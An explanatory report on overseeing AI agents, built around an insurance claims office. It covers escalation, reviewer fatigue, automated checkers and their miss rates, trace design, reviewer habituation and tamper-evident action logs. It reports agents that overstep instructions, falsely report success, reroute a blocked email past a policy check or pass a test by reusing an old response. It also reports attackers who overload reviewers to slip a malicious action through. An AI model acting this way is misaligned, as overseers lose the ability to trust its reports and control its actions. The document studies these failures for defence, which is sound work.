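Escalating too little lets the guard's mistakes through, and escalating too much wears out the reviewer. However, Turan assumed the fatigue curve, choosing its slope and minimum without fitting them to real people, and says that the result follows directly from this assumption. The curve also omits recovery after a break and starts from a perfect reviewer, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulation supports the general point that more escalation can be less safe, but 64% is not a reliable target.

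The formula is still useful for estimating the effect of workload. At fifteen minutes per claim, a reviewer completes 30 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and starts fresh each morning, reliability would still be 90% on the last claim. At 36 seconds per claim, the same reviewer would complete 750 and spend nearly the whole day at minimum reliability. Real capacity probably depends on the time and difficulty of reviews as well as their number.

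Attackers can also exploit overload. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, the reviewer tires so quickly that the attack succeeds 40% of the time with only 50 harmless actions. If it escalates 26%, the success rate stays at zero until there are about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster could try this on the insurer by filing many odd but valid claims before the false one.

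### When the agent asks for help

An agent may detect details of a case that a fixed rule or risk score would miss, such as two clauses that seem to contradict each other. Its requests for help are useful only if they come at the right times. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, including loan approvals, content moderation and hotel bookings. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked it whether to act on the prediction or escalate.

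The models had very different thresholds. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. For two models, the estimated threshold was over 100%, so they would tend to escalate even at 100% accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. An office's review queue could therefore double or nearly disappear when it replaces its agent's model, even if its policies stay the same. When the researchers withheld the accuracy information, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

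Instructions can help an agent decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating and gave it more time to reason. Its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65% to 87%. Another model, trained to calculate whether to escalate, made almost no errors, even on a type of task left out of its training. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, its score dropped to about 84% because it made up a figure. An agent in a claims office isn't given the true chance of error for each claim, so it has to estimate that chance, which is harder than the calculation.

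Tests in which agents have to notice missing information are less encouraging. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), leading models completed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for it. Training improved one smaller model's judgment, so the weakness may not be permanent. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that every model it tested stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Asking an agent whether it would escalate a claim is therefore a poor test, and the office should instead give it the claim and its payment tool and see what it does.

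### What usage data says about asking and interrupting

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that, in 500,000 sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the agent can recognize its own uncertainty to some extent, but adds that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

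The reasons for stopping make the comparison weaker evidence of good escalation. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to collect diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to seek approval for an action in only 11%. People also often interrupted for reasons unrelated to safety. The two most common were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

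Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval and interruptions as a switch to active monitoring, but also offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and new users may approve each action only because that was the default setting. Software is also unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. The shift might be slower where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it, as with some insurance claims.

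The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of the agent's steps alone. Most steps may need no correction, so this doesn't prove neglect. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 over a few months while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

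The survey by Wu and colleagues challenges Anthropic's reading more strongly. If developers who grant more autonomy made up for it with closer supervision, they would examine risky actions more carefully or use more safeguards. Wu and colleagues found no sign of either. Greater autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and with greater use of safeguards in none of 110. However, 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and both sets of answers are self-reported. Some experienced users probably monitor their agents well, but an interruption rate of 9% can't show how many problems they miss.

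### How an automated checker sorts actions

An automated checker can examine far more actions than a person can, but Anthropic's checker for Claude Code still skips tools that only read or search files. It also skips edits inside the project folder, which developers can review and undo later. It checks most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services. A claims office could similarly let agents read files and draft letters without a check, and check only payments, refusals and changes to customer records.

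The checker first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons about it at more length in a second look. The second look reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary tool calls, but it also raised the share of missed cases, among real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had consented to. An office with reviewers to spare could send them some of the actions that the second look cleared.

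When an action is blocked, the agent usually receives the reason and tries a safer approach without involving a person. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and if no user is present, it stops the run. Cursor's coding agent works similarly. Its checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Waiting for repeated blocks keeps escalations low, but counting blocks is a crude way to decide what a person should see. Staff would want to know if a claims agent tried to send money to a stranger's bank account, but an agent that tried this once and then corrected itself would never reach the limit.

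To test the checker against deliberate attacks, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because these attacks were designed to expose weaknesses. Ordinary use may not be easier, though, because the earlier 17% miss rate came from agents that went too far while trying to help, and those actions can look more legitimate than an attack.

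### AI supervisors in a simulated back office

Most evidence on automated checkers comes from coding. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI supervisors on work closer to that of a claims office, using a simulated back office of an online retailer where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. The tasks include outdated policies, customers with the same name and refunds already paid.

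The supervisor saw each irreversible action before the agent carried it out, without knowing whether the run would succeed, and could replace one action per run. Canale and Soulis then restored the simulation to that point, made the replacement and let the original agent continue from there five times. For comparison, they also ran five continuations with the agent's original action, so that the supervisor got no credit for fixing mistakes the agent would have corrected anyway.

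Five AI supervisors each monitored 87 runs, 62 of which were heading for failure. They intervened in 59 to 62 of the failing runs and in 1 to 8 of the 25 successful ones. Their interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by 31 to 46 percentage points, so they were much better at intervening in failing runs than at repairing them with a single action. This matters less for escalation, where the supervisor only needs to pick the right case and a person can work out the repair.

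False alarms did almost no harm in the simulation, because the agent usually still finished the task. They would be a problem if each one took fifteen minutes of a reviewer's time. False-alarm rates of 4% to 32% would send between 392 and 3,136 of the office's 9,800 correct claims to a reviewer unnecessarily. Twenty-five successful runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but even the 4% rate would use up nearly all of the staff's 400 reviews.

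Models that explained failures well did not always prevent them well. When told that a run had failed and asked to repair it, GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points, one of the better results. As a live supervisor, it raised the rate by 31 points, the lowest of the five. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, raised the rate by 44 points as a live supervisor. An office choosing a checker should therefore test it on live cases, and may not need the most expensive model.

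The agents in these runs were small models, and Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agents made repeatedly. When the researchers tried to collect similar failures from a stronger agent, none met their criteria. It is still unknown how well the supervisors would catch a strong agent's rarer mistakes.

### Errors that the agent and the checker share

A checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agents. Suppose the agents make 200 scattered errors a week and also misread a policy clause on 150 claims. A checker that misses a random 10% of errors would leave about 35 of the 350 uncaught. If it also misread the clause in the same way, it would miss all 150 of those errors and about 20 of the scattered ones, or 170 in total.

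There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer, shared an architecture, or were both more accurate. Choosing a checker from a different company may reduce the overlap, but choosing two highly accurate models could bring some of it back.

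*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, even though the two are different kinds of AI judge. Combining them brought only small gains. Possible causes include overly literal reading and unwritten conventions. Such conventions are common in insurance, where experienced staff may know how the company applies a clause even though the policy doesn't explain it.

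Giving the checker a different method or different evidence is more promising. An ordinary program that subtracts the excess listed in the policy database from the invoice total can't misread the clause, although it will repeat any error in the database. Anthropic's checker uses the same kind of model as the agent but doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its result. The two models could still misinterpret the policy in the same way.

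### The confident mistake

Some errors set off none of the four triggers. Suppose the insurance policy doubles the excess to 100 euros for a second phone claim within twelve months. A customer who claimed in November claims again in February. The agent finds the earlier claim but counts by calendar year, so it subtracts 50 euros from the 240-euro repair and pays 190 instead of 140. The payment is well below the limit and the office could recover it, so no fixed rule applies. The claim has a low risk score, the agent's confidence is 97%, and the checker also counts by calendar year. The customer is unlikely to complain about an overpayment.

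The cost rule doesn't help, because it relies on the estimated chance of error. With a 3% chance of error, a 50-euro loss and a catch rate of 0.6, a review costs 6 euros and appears to save only 90 cents. Lowering the threshold enough to send this claim to review would also send thousands of correct ones.

Confident errors like this aren't unusual. *HiL-Bench* describes the typical pattern for leading models as "confident failure", in which an agent never asks and delivers a plausible but wrong result. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), two models made their first error between a fifth and a third of the way through a task, and both reported confidence above 84% at that step. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when the system's records show otherwise. On a set of everyday app tasks, these false reports accounted for 75.8%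 of failures among agents that explicitly declare when they have finished.

False reports of success are the easier kind of error to catch. If the agent tells a customer it has sent a refund, a program can check the bank records for the payment. The doubled excess is harder to catch because every record shows the same 190-euro payment, and only someone who applies the policy correctly will see that the amount is wrong.

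Escalation can also hide these errors. If staff check only the claims that the triggers select, the office never learns how often the agent is wrong on the rest. A risk score trained on those reviews will stay low for second claims, and the office may take the lack of recorded errors as evidence that the score is right. To find the errors, the office has to use some of its 400 reviews on claims chosen at random, regardless of the triggers.

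## Review of finished work and what reviewers are shown

Random checks of this kind are usually after-the-fact reviews, in which a person examines an agent's decision once it is complete, often after the money has gone out. She can correct the result but, unlike a reviewer at an approval gate, can't prevent it. She also didn't see the agent do the work, so she depends on what the office shows her.

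### Trace, summary, explanation and independent evidence

| Material | Example from the phone claim | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Read the invoice, looked up the cover, subtracted 50 from 240, requested a payment of 190 | The agent's steps, as far as the system recorded them |
| Summary | "Phone repair approved, less excess" | The gist, without whatever the writer left out |
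| Explanation | "The excess is 50 euros because this is the first claim this year" | A reason she can check, which may not be what produced the decision |
| Independent evidence | The repair shop's invoice, the policy text, the bank's record of the payment | Whether the decision fits facts that the agent didn't write |

Products often show reviewers a mix of the agent's own accounts and more independent evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" for everything a system shows about its progress, including plans, descriptions of actions, summaries, citations and screenshots. Even screenshots are only partly independent. They show a page that the agent didn't write, but the system chooses when to take them, and some in the paper's research were taken before the page had loaded.

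A pizza order from the same research shows why the difference matters. A participant was using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, to add a Hawaiian pizza, garlic puffs and fries to an online cart. The agent's record listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

This case is hard because the participant did review the work, and the record was easy to understand. A longer account of how the agent added the third item would only have repeated the mistake. Looking at the cart would have helped. In the claims office, the same thing could happen if the payment system rejected a transfer and the agent still recorded it as paid. A good trace therefore shows the other system's reply, or the final state of the account, next to the agent's description.

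### Three studies of trace design

The pizza order came from the first of three small studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Its participants ran three tasks at once and used the standard trace, a long list of steps with summaries in between. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the right answer. Many found the trace wordy and repetitive, and several focused on the final result. One saw that the agent wasn't on the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

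For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the main steps, and a cited summary linked phrases to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions behind it. Participants judged finished answers with each display and could always open the full trace.

| Display | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time per answer |
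|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People did best with the specification, but each display had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. People also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, and this extra checking may have helped as much as the display.

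The third study tested a final interface on 12 new people. The interface kept the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant step and screenshot. Each person judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace, and half of the answers were wrong. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the standard trace, but with so few people, the true time saving could be zero.

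Accuracy hardly changed. People made 37 correct judgments out of 48 (77%) with the new interface and 35 (73%) with the standard trace. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgments came from rejecting fewer right answers. When they missed an error, their confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

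The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers prepared the ticks from the agent's own trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got one, as the missing pizza item would have. But the study may have understated the new interface's benefit, because participants could use the browser freely and many redid the task themselves. People checking low-stakes work would rarely redo it.

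### Why a reasonable process misleads

When people in the second study accepted wrong answers, they often explained that the agent's steps seemed logical or resembled what they would have done. Reasonable-looking steps are weak evidence that an answer is correct if wrong answers tend to have them too. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong, and the steps look reasonable for 95% of the correct claims and 90% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who sees reasonable steps should still put the chance of error at 1.9%. If she instead works out the payment from the invoice and policy, her figure might match the agent's for 99% of correct claims and 5% of wrong ones. A match would then lower the chance of error to 0.1%.

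Many errors occur within a sensible step. The agent is right to look up the excess, whether it then applies 50 euros or 100. In the second phone claim, where the agent counts by calendar year, the trace would show that it found an earlier claim, checked the policy and subtracted an excess, which are all sensible steps. A list of steps also tends to leave out what the agent failed to do. In the recipe task, the agent often didn't scroll down to the section with the relevant recipes, and a reviewer had to know about that section to notice the omission.

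Reviewers still need to consider the process, because a correct answer can come from a bad method. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures. The fly it used happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result was within the permitted margin and initially passed as correct.

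A claims agent could make a similar mistake by paying 190 euros because that is the usual amount for a phone repair. Recalculating the claim would reveal nothing wrong if 190 happened to be correct, but the next customer might be owed 320. The reviewer needs to check that the agent took the steps the policy requires, rather than judge whether the process seems sensible overall.

Reading everything is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages (7,230 words) to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them, twice the time the claims office has for a careful review. Asking the agent to explain its actions would be quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

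The laboratory's lead researcher used a quick visual check on another task, in which an agent labelled when a fly's leg was on the ground. He plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. This kind of check catches only some errors. When data passes between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one, every label can shift by a video frame while the plot still looks plausible. For phone claims, a useful equivalent would show the date of any earlier claim, the twelve-month rule and the excess side by side.

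### Shortcuts in daily work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft. The developers talked about reviewing finished work more than any other kind of oversight, and they rarely watched agents in real time. They found it hard to review code they hadn't written. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting, and another struggled to change even a font size. When they asked an agent to fix something, they had to review all the code again in case the agent had changed other parts.

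The developers relied on four shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of work rather than laziness. Some are more defensible than others. Tests can provide independent evidence if a person has checked that they cover the right behaviour, but tests the agent wrote may be based on the same misunderstanding as its code. One developer took no shortcuts, reading and approving every line because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. The interviews can't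 show how many errors each approach let through.

### Pointing reviewers to consequential choices

Even good tests can miss an important change. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) introduced AgentMonBench, which tests whether AI monitors can find decisions that a person should check. For one part of it, the team made 500 software changes that altered documented behaviour but still passed all the existing tests. For example, a program that scores answers stops requiring an exact match and accepts answers with a similar meaning, so its scores no longer measure the same thing.

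Another part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor receives only the part of the session before the objection and has to pick out the decision the user should have checked and the evidence for it. If monitors could do this well, a reviewer could go straight to a decision such as deleting saved data, without reading the whole trace.

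Sun and colleagues also developed a way to organise the trace for the monitor. An ordinary program groups the records of each activity by what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it replied, with links to the originals, so no language model rewrites the evidence. The eight models they tested found at least one key piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions with the original trace and 37% to 61% with the organised version, and every model improved. The three models whose results they broke down by session length did worse on longer sessions. With the original trace, they averaged 67% on the shortest third of sessions and 42% on the longest third.

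The best monitor therefore missed all the key evidence in about four sessions out of ten. The benchmark tested only AI monitors, so it can't show whether people make better decisions with their help. In five demonstrations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the added review exposed problems that the agent otherwise didn't disclose, such as a connection test that passed by reusing an old response. These examples are promising, but people using the final Microsoft interface, which also pointed them to relevant evidence, missed just as many errors. If a monitor highlights one choice in a claim, the reviewer may assume the rest is fine.

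### Rising approval on GitHub

The Microsoft sessions lasted an hour each, too short to show how reviewers change with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied seven months of reviews on GitHub, a website where developers store code and discuss proposed changes. They analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes, and divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths.

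| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Even in the last tenth, most reviews did not end in approval.

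There are two main explanations for the rise in approval of agents' code. Reviewers may have become habituated, approving the code with less and less thought, or they may have learned that it deserved more trust. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. The typical size of the changes stayed about the same, so reviewers weren't just getting smaller ones. They also weren't becoming more lenient in general, since approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

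However, improvement in the agents could also explain all of this. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and better code would raise approval for agents but not for people. A reviewer who finds fewer problems will also write fewer comments, even if she reads just as carefully. It can even be sensible to check less on purpose, because each review is less valuable when errors are less likely. In the researchers' statistical analysis, approval depended more on a reviewer's experience than on the date. This is some evidence that improvement isn't the whole explanation, but the two effects are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience over time.

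The researchers did not measure the quality of the code, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if quality had improved. Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes the time a change spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't settle whether the rising approval was justified. Records of faults later found in approved code would be more useful. If the fault rate stayed level or fell as approval rose, the reviewers' trust was probably justified.

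### When a better AI gets less scrutiny

An earlier experiment did have correct answers to check people's judgments against. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills. One group of recruiters received recommendations from an AI that was about 85% accurate, and another from one that was about 75% accurate. A third group received perfect recommendations, and a fourth received none. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was.

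Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application and followed the recommendations less often than those with the 85% AI. They also made somewhat better judgments, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, not on the count of right and wrong decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, and the group with perfect recommendations did best.

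Dell’Acqua explains the result with a model in which checking takes effort. In a simplified version, a person who checks is always right, but checking is worthwhile only if the AI has at least a 20% chance of being wrong. Someone whose AI is right 75% of the time therefore checks every application and gets them all right, while someone whose AI is right 85% of the time checks none and is right 85% of the time. The real recruiters behaved far less extremely than this. They also received the AI’s advice before deciding, whereas a claims reviewer examines a decision that the agent has already made.

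The result doesn't justify choosing a worse agent for the claims office, because any gain in attention would affect only the 400 claims that staff review, while the extra errors would also affect the other 9,600. It suggests that reviewers will put in less effort as the agent improves, even if nobody tells them to. The advantage of the 75% AI came mostly from experienced recruiters, who were better able to improve on its advice, so an office has more to lose if its reviewers' skills decline.

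### Loss of skill and the proposed remedies

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents causes such a decline, much as Bainbridge warned automation would. It also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired reviewers approve confident summaries without checking them, the agent may learn to produce more of those summaries.

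Their paper sets out a position and draws on earlier research, much of it about other uses of AI. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. That is a plausible reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show how much skill a claims adjuster would lose in a year. Neither the Microsoft studies nor the GitHub study tested reviewers' unaided skill before and after a long period of supervising agents.

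The evidence for the proposed remedies is uneven.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence beside the agent's account | Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals when prompts showed recorded evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no meaningful gain in accuracy for finished work, where both displays already included screenshots |
| A list of the agent's assumptions | Tested only together with other features; participants liked it |
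| Reviewer records her own answer first | Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research on AI-assisted decisions, but did not test it with agents |
| Rotation of reviewers | Proposed by Yu and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues, who did not test it |
| Regular practice without AI | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, who did not test it |

Of these, only independent evidence could have exposed the missing pizza item, and it seems worth including even though its benefit for finished work is unproven. A list of assumptions would help with the second phone claim if it included "counted earlier claims by calendar year". But an agent that never considered another way of counting may not recognise this as an assumption. The office could avoid this problem by writing a fixed list for each type of claim, including the period counted, the excess applied and the limit of cover, and having a program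 fill it in from the records.

Whether rotation helps depends on what reviewers rotate to. In the GitHub study, people who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, though the numbers were small, so moving a reviewer from one agent to another may do little. If she moved instead to claims that staff decide without an agent, she would get a break from reviewing and some practice at deciding claims.

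Staff could practise deciding claims, as Bainbridge's argument suggests, by recording their own answers on some finished claims before they see the agent's decision. On the second phone claim, someone who knew the twelve-month rule would write 140 euros, then find that the agent had paid 190. If each of these reviews took 20 minutes instead of 15, doing 100 of the 400 weekly reviews this way would take an extra 500 minutes, leaving time for about 33 fewer ordinary reviews.

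## What an action log must record and how it is protected

A reviewer who opens a finished claim, or practises on an old one, can use only what the office kept. Most of that comes from the action log, which the system writes as events happen. If the trace reviewers see is confusing, designers can rebuild it from a good log, but they can't add an event that nobody recorded. An action log differs from the debugging logs that developers keep to find faults, which might record that a payment call took 800 milliseconds but not whose account received the money.

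### Five questions for an auditor

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict an auditor has to reach. A full verdict covers the action, its context, whether the action followed the policy, who or what was responsible, and how trustworthy the record is.

| Question | What the log needs | How a claims log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? (action recoverability) | Every relevant action, with its inputs and result | It shows a payment but not the amount |
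| In what context? (lifecycle coverage) | Retries, refusals, approvals and handovers | It omits an earlier request that the payment system refused |
| Did it follow the policy? (policy checkability) | Every field the rule depends on | It has no approval identifier |
| Who was responsible? (responsibility attribution) | The chain from the program that acted back to whoever started the task | It names the payment program but not the agent that called it |
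| Can anyone trust the record? (evidence integrity) | Protection that reveals later changes | An administrator can edit entries unnoticed |

A log can have an entry for every action and still omit necessary detail. If each payment entry keeps only two of the five fields needed to reconstruct the payment, the log covers 100% of payments but preserves only 40% of the necessary fields. Nian and colleagues therefore measure coverage and detail separately.

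Context can change the meaning of an action. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. An auditor who sees only the email that went out can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or an attempt to get round the check.

Gaps in the log are also ambiguous, since a missing approval entry could mean that nobody approved the claim or that the system failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but they consider the problem unsolved. For small payments, the claims office could at least write "approval not required" instead of leaving a blank.

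### The entries for one claim

Suppose the office requires prior approval for payments above 200 euros. A customer claims 310 euros for a tablet repair, with an excess of 50 euros, so the office owes 260. The agent leaves out the excess at first.

| Time | Event | What the entry records |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Claim received | Claim number, location of the form, photograph and invoice, and a hash of each file |
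| 09:14:02 | Configuration | Model version, version 31 of the agent's instructions, July 2026 policy terms |
| 09:14:07 | Query to the cover database | Input: customer number. Result: cover active, excess 50 euros, no earlier claims |
| 09:14:15 | Payment refused | Agent requested 310 euros; payment system refused because this ignored the excess |
| 09:14:21 | Payment held | Agent requested 260 euros, which is above the approval limit |
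| 09:52:40 | Approval A-881 | Reviewer 7 allowed 260 euros to the stated account, with a copy of the prompt she saw |
| 09:52:41 | Payment attempt | Approval A-881, payment reference P-5520; no reply from the bank |
| 09:52:47 | Retry | Same approval and reference; bank confirmed 260 euros |
| Two days later | Override | Supervisor 2 waived the excess after a complaint, paid another 50 euros and gave the reason |

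A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The hashes let a later reviewer confirm that the invoice in storage is the one the agent received. The log itself must include the result from the cover database, because the database may show a different excess next year.

The shared payment reference shows that the two attempts were for a single payment. Without it, someone reading the log might conclude that the office had paid 520 euros. The override entry does not overwrite the earlier decision, so the office can still see what the agent originally decided.

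The configuration entry is useful only if someone can look up what version 31 of the instructions contained. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record of changes that links models, training data, instructions and tests to the people who approved them. In one of its hypothetical cases, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that later proves unsuitable. The bank needs to know which model, instructions and settings were in use at the time, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files, development tools and email threads.

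Ojewale and colleagues also want a record of waivers, with their reasons and scope. If a claims manager suspends the 200-euro rule for a week after a storm and nobody records it, that week's payments will later look like violations. Nian and colleagues point out that this kind of record covers a model's life cycle but omits an agent's tool calls and retries. The office therefore needs both an action log, which shows that the agent used version 31, and a change record, which shows what that version was and who allowed it.

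### How one missing field defeats a rule

Suppose the log records that reviewer 7 clicked "allow" at 09:52:40, but has no approval identifier or other link between the click and a payment. A payment of 260 euros follows one second later. The reviewer was working through a queue, so the click may have been for a different payment, despite the close timing.

Nian and colleagues show why a longer log would not help. They consider rules that a program can check from recorded fields, and allow three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record can't decide the question. The 200-euro rule needs the amount, the time of the payment, an identifier for its approval and the time of that approval. A checking program collects the fields from every entry that could bear on the rule, including the approval entries. It can reach a verdict only if

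*F*(rule) ⊆ *F*(log),

which means that every field the rule needs is somewhere among the fields the log has kept. If the approval identifier appears in none of the entries, the condition fails. The office could also store the agent's confidence, its processing times and every page it read, and the result would still be undecidable. If 1,500 payments a week exceed 200 euros, the office can't show from this log that any of them complied.

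The proof follows almost directly from the definition of a rule needing a field, and Nian and colleagues say themselves that the result isn't deep. The identifier is necessary only for payments above the limit, since a payment of 190 euros complies whatever the approval record contains. Even above the limit, the approval system might keep its own records that show whether a payment complied. And no extra field would let a program decide a vaguer question, such as whether a refusal letter was considerate. Still, the result is a good reason to list the fields each rule needs before choosing what to log.

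### The cost of recording and the cost of not recording

Recording each call doesn't have to slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues report measurements of Aegis, a program some of them developed to intercept each tool call, check it against policy and write a protected record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. By comparison, a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. If each of the office's 10,000 claims needed ten tool calls, the median delay would add about 14 minutes of machine time a week.

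False alarms could be a bigger problem. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, 100,000 harmless calls would produce 1,200 false alarms. The office could avoid most of these by recording every call but blocking only a few kinds.

When records are missing, software can recover only part of what they would have shown. Nian and colleagues also describe a test in which several agents write a text together and only the final text survives. Each agent slightly shifts its word choices according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical mark that an auditor with the keys can look for. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored only 21.5% to 24.5% on attribution, while other methods scored at most 4.2%.

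In the claims office, this might show which agent wrote a sentence in a refusal letter, if the office had set up the marks beforehand. It could not show whether anyone approved a payment. The researchers got all of these results with their own tools and have not yet tested a complete audit on a working system.

### Protecting entries from later changes

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four ascending levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains and digital signatures. Only two of the existing approaches they reviewed had any protection that would reveal tampering.

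Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't let users change or delete old ones. This prevents many accidental or casual changes, but an administrator who controls the disk may still be able to replace the whole file.

A hash chain makes such a change visible by linking each entry to the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here, *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two, and *H* is the function that turns the result into a new hash. A toy version that is easy to check by hand starts with a hash of 1. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount in the entry and keeps the last three digits. Someone might later change the excess from 50 euros to 100 to make the customer's payment look too high.

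| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice, 310 euros | 317 | 317 |
| Excess, 50 euros, changed to 100 | 269 | 319 |
| Payment, 260 euros | 143 | 493 |

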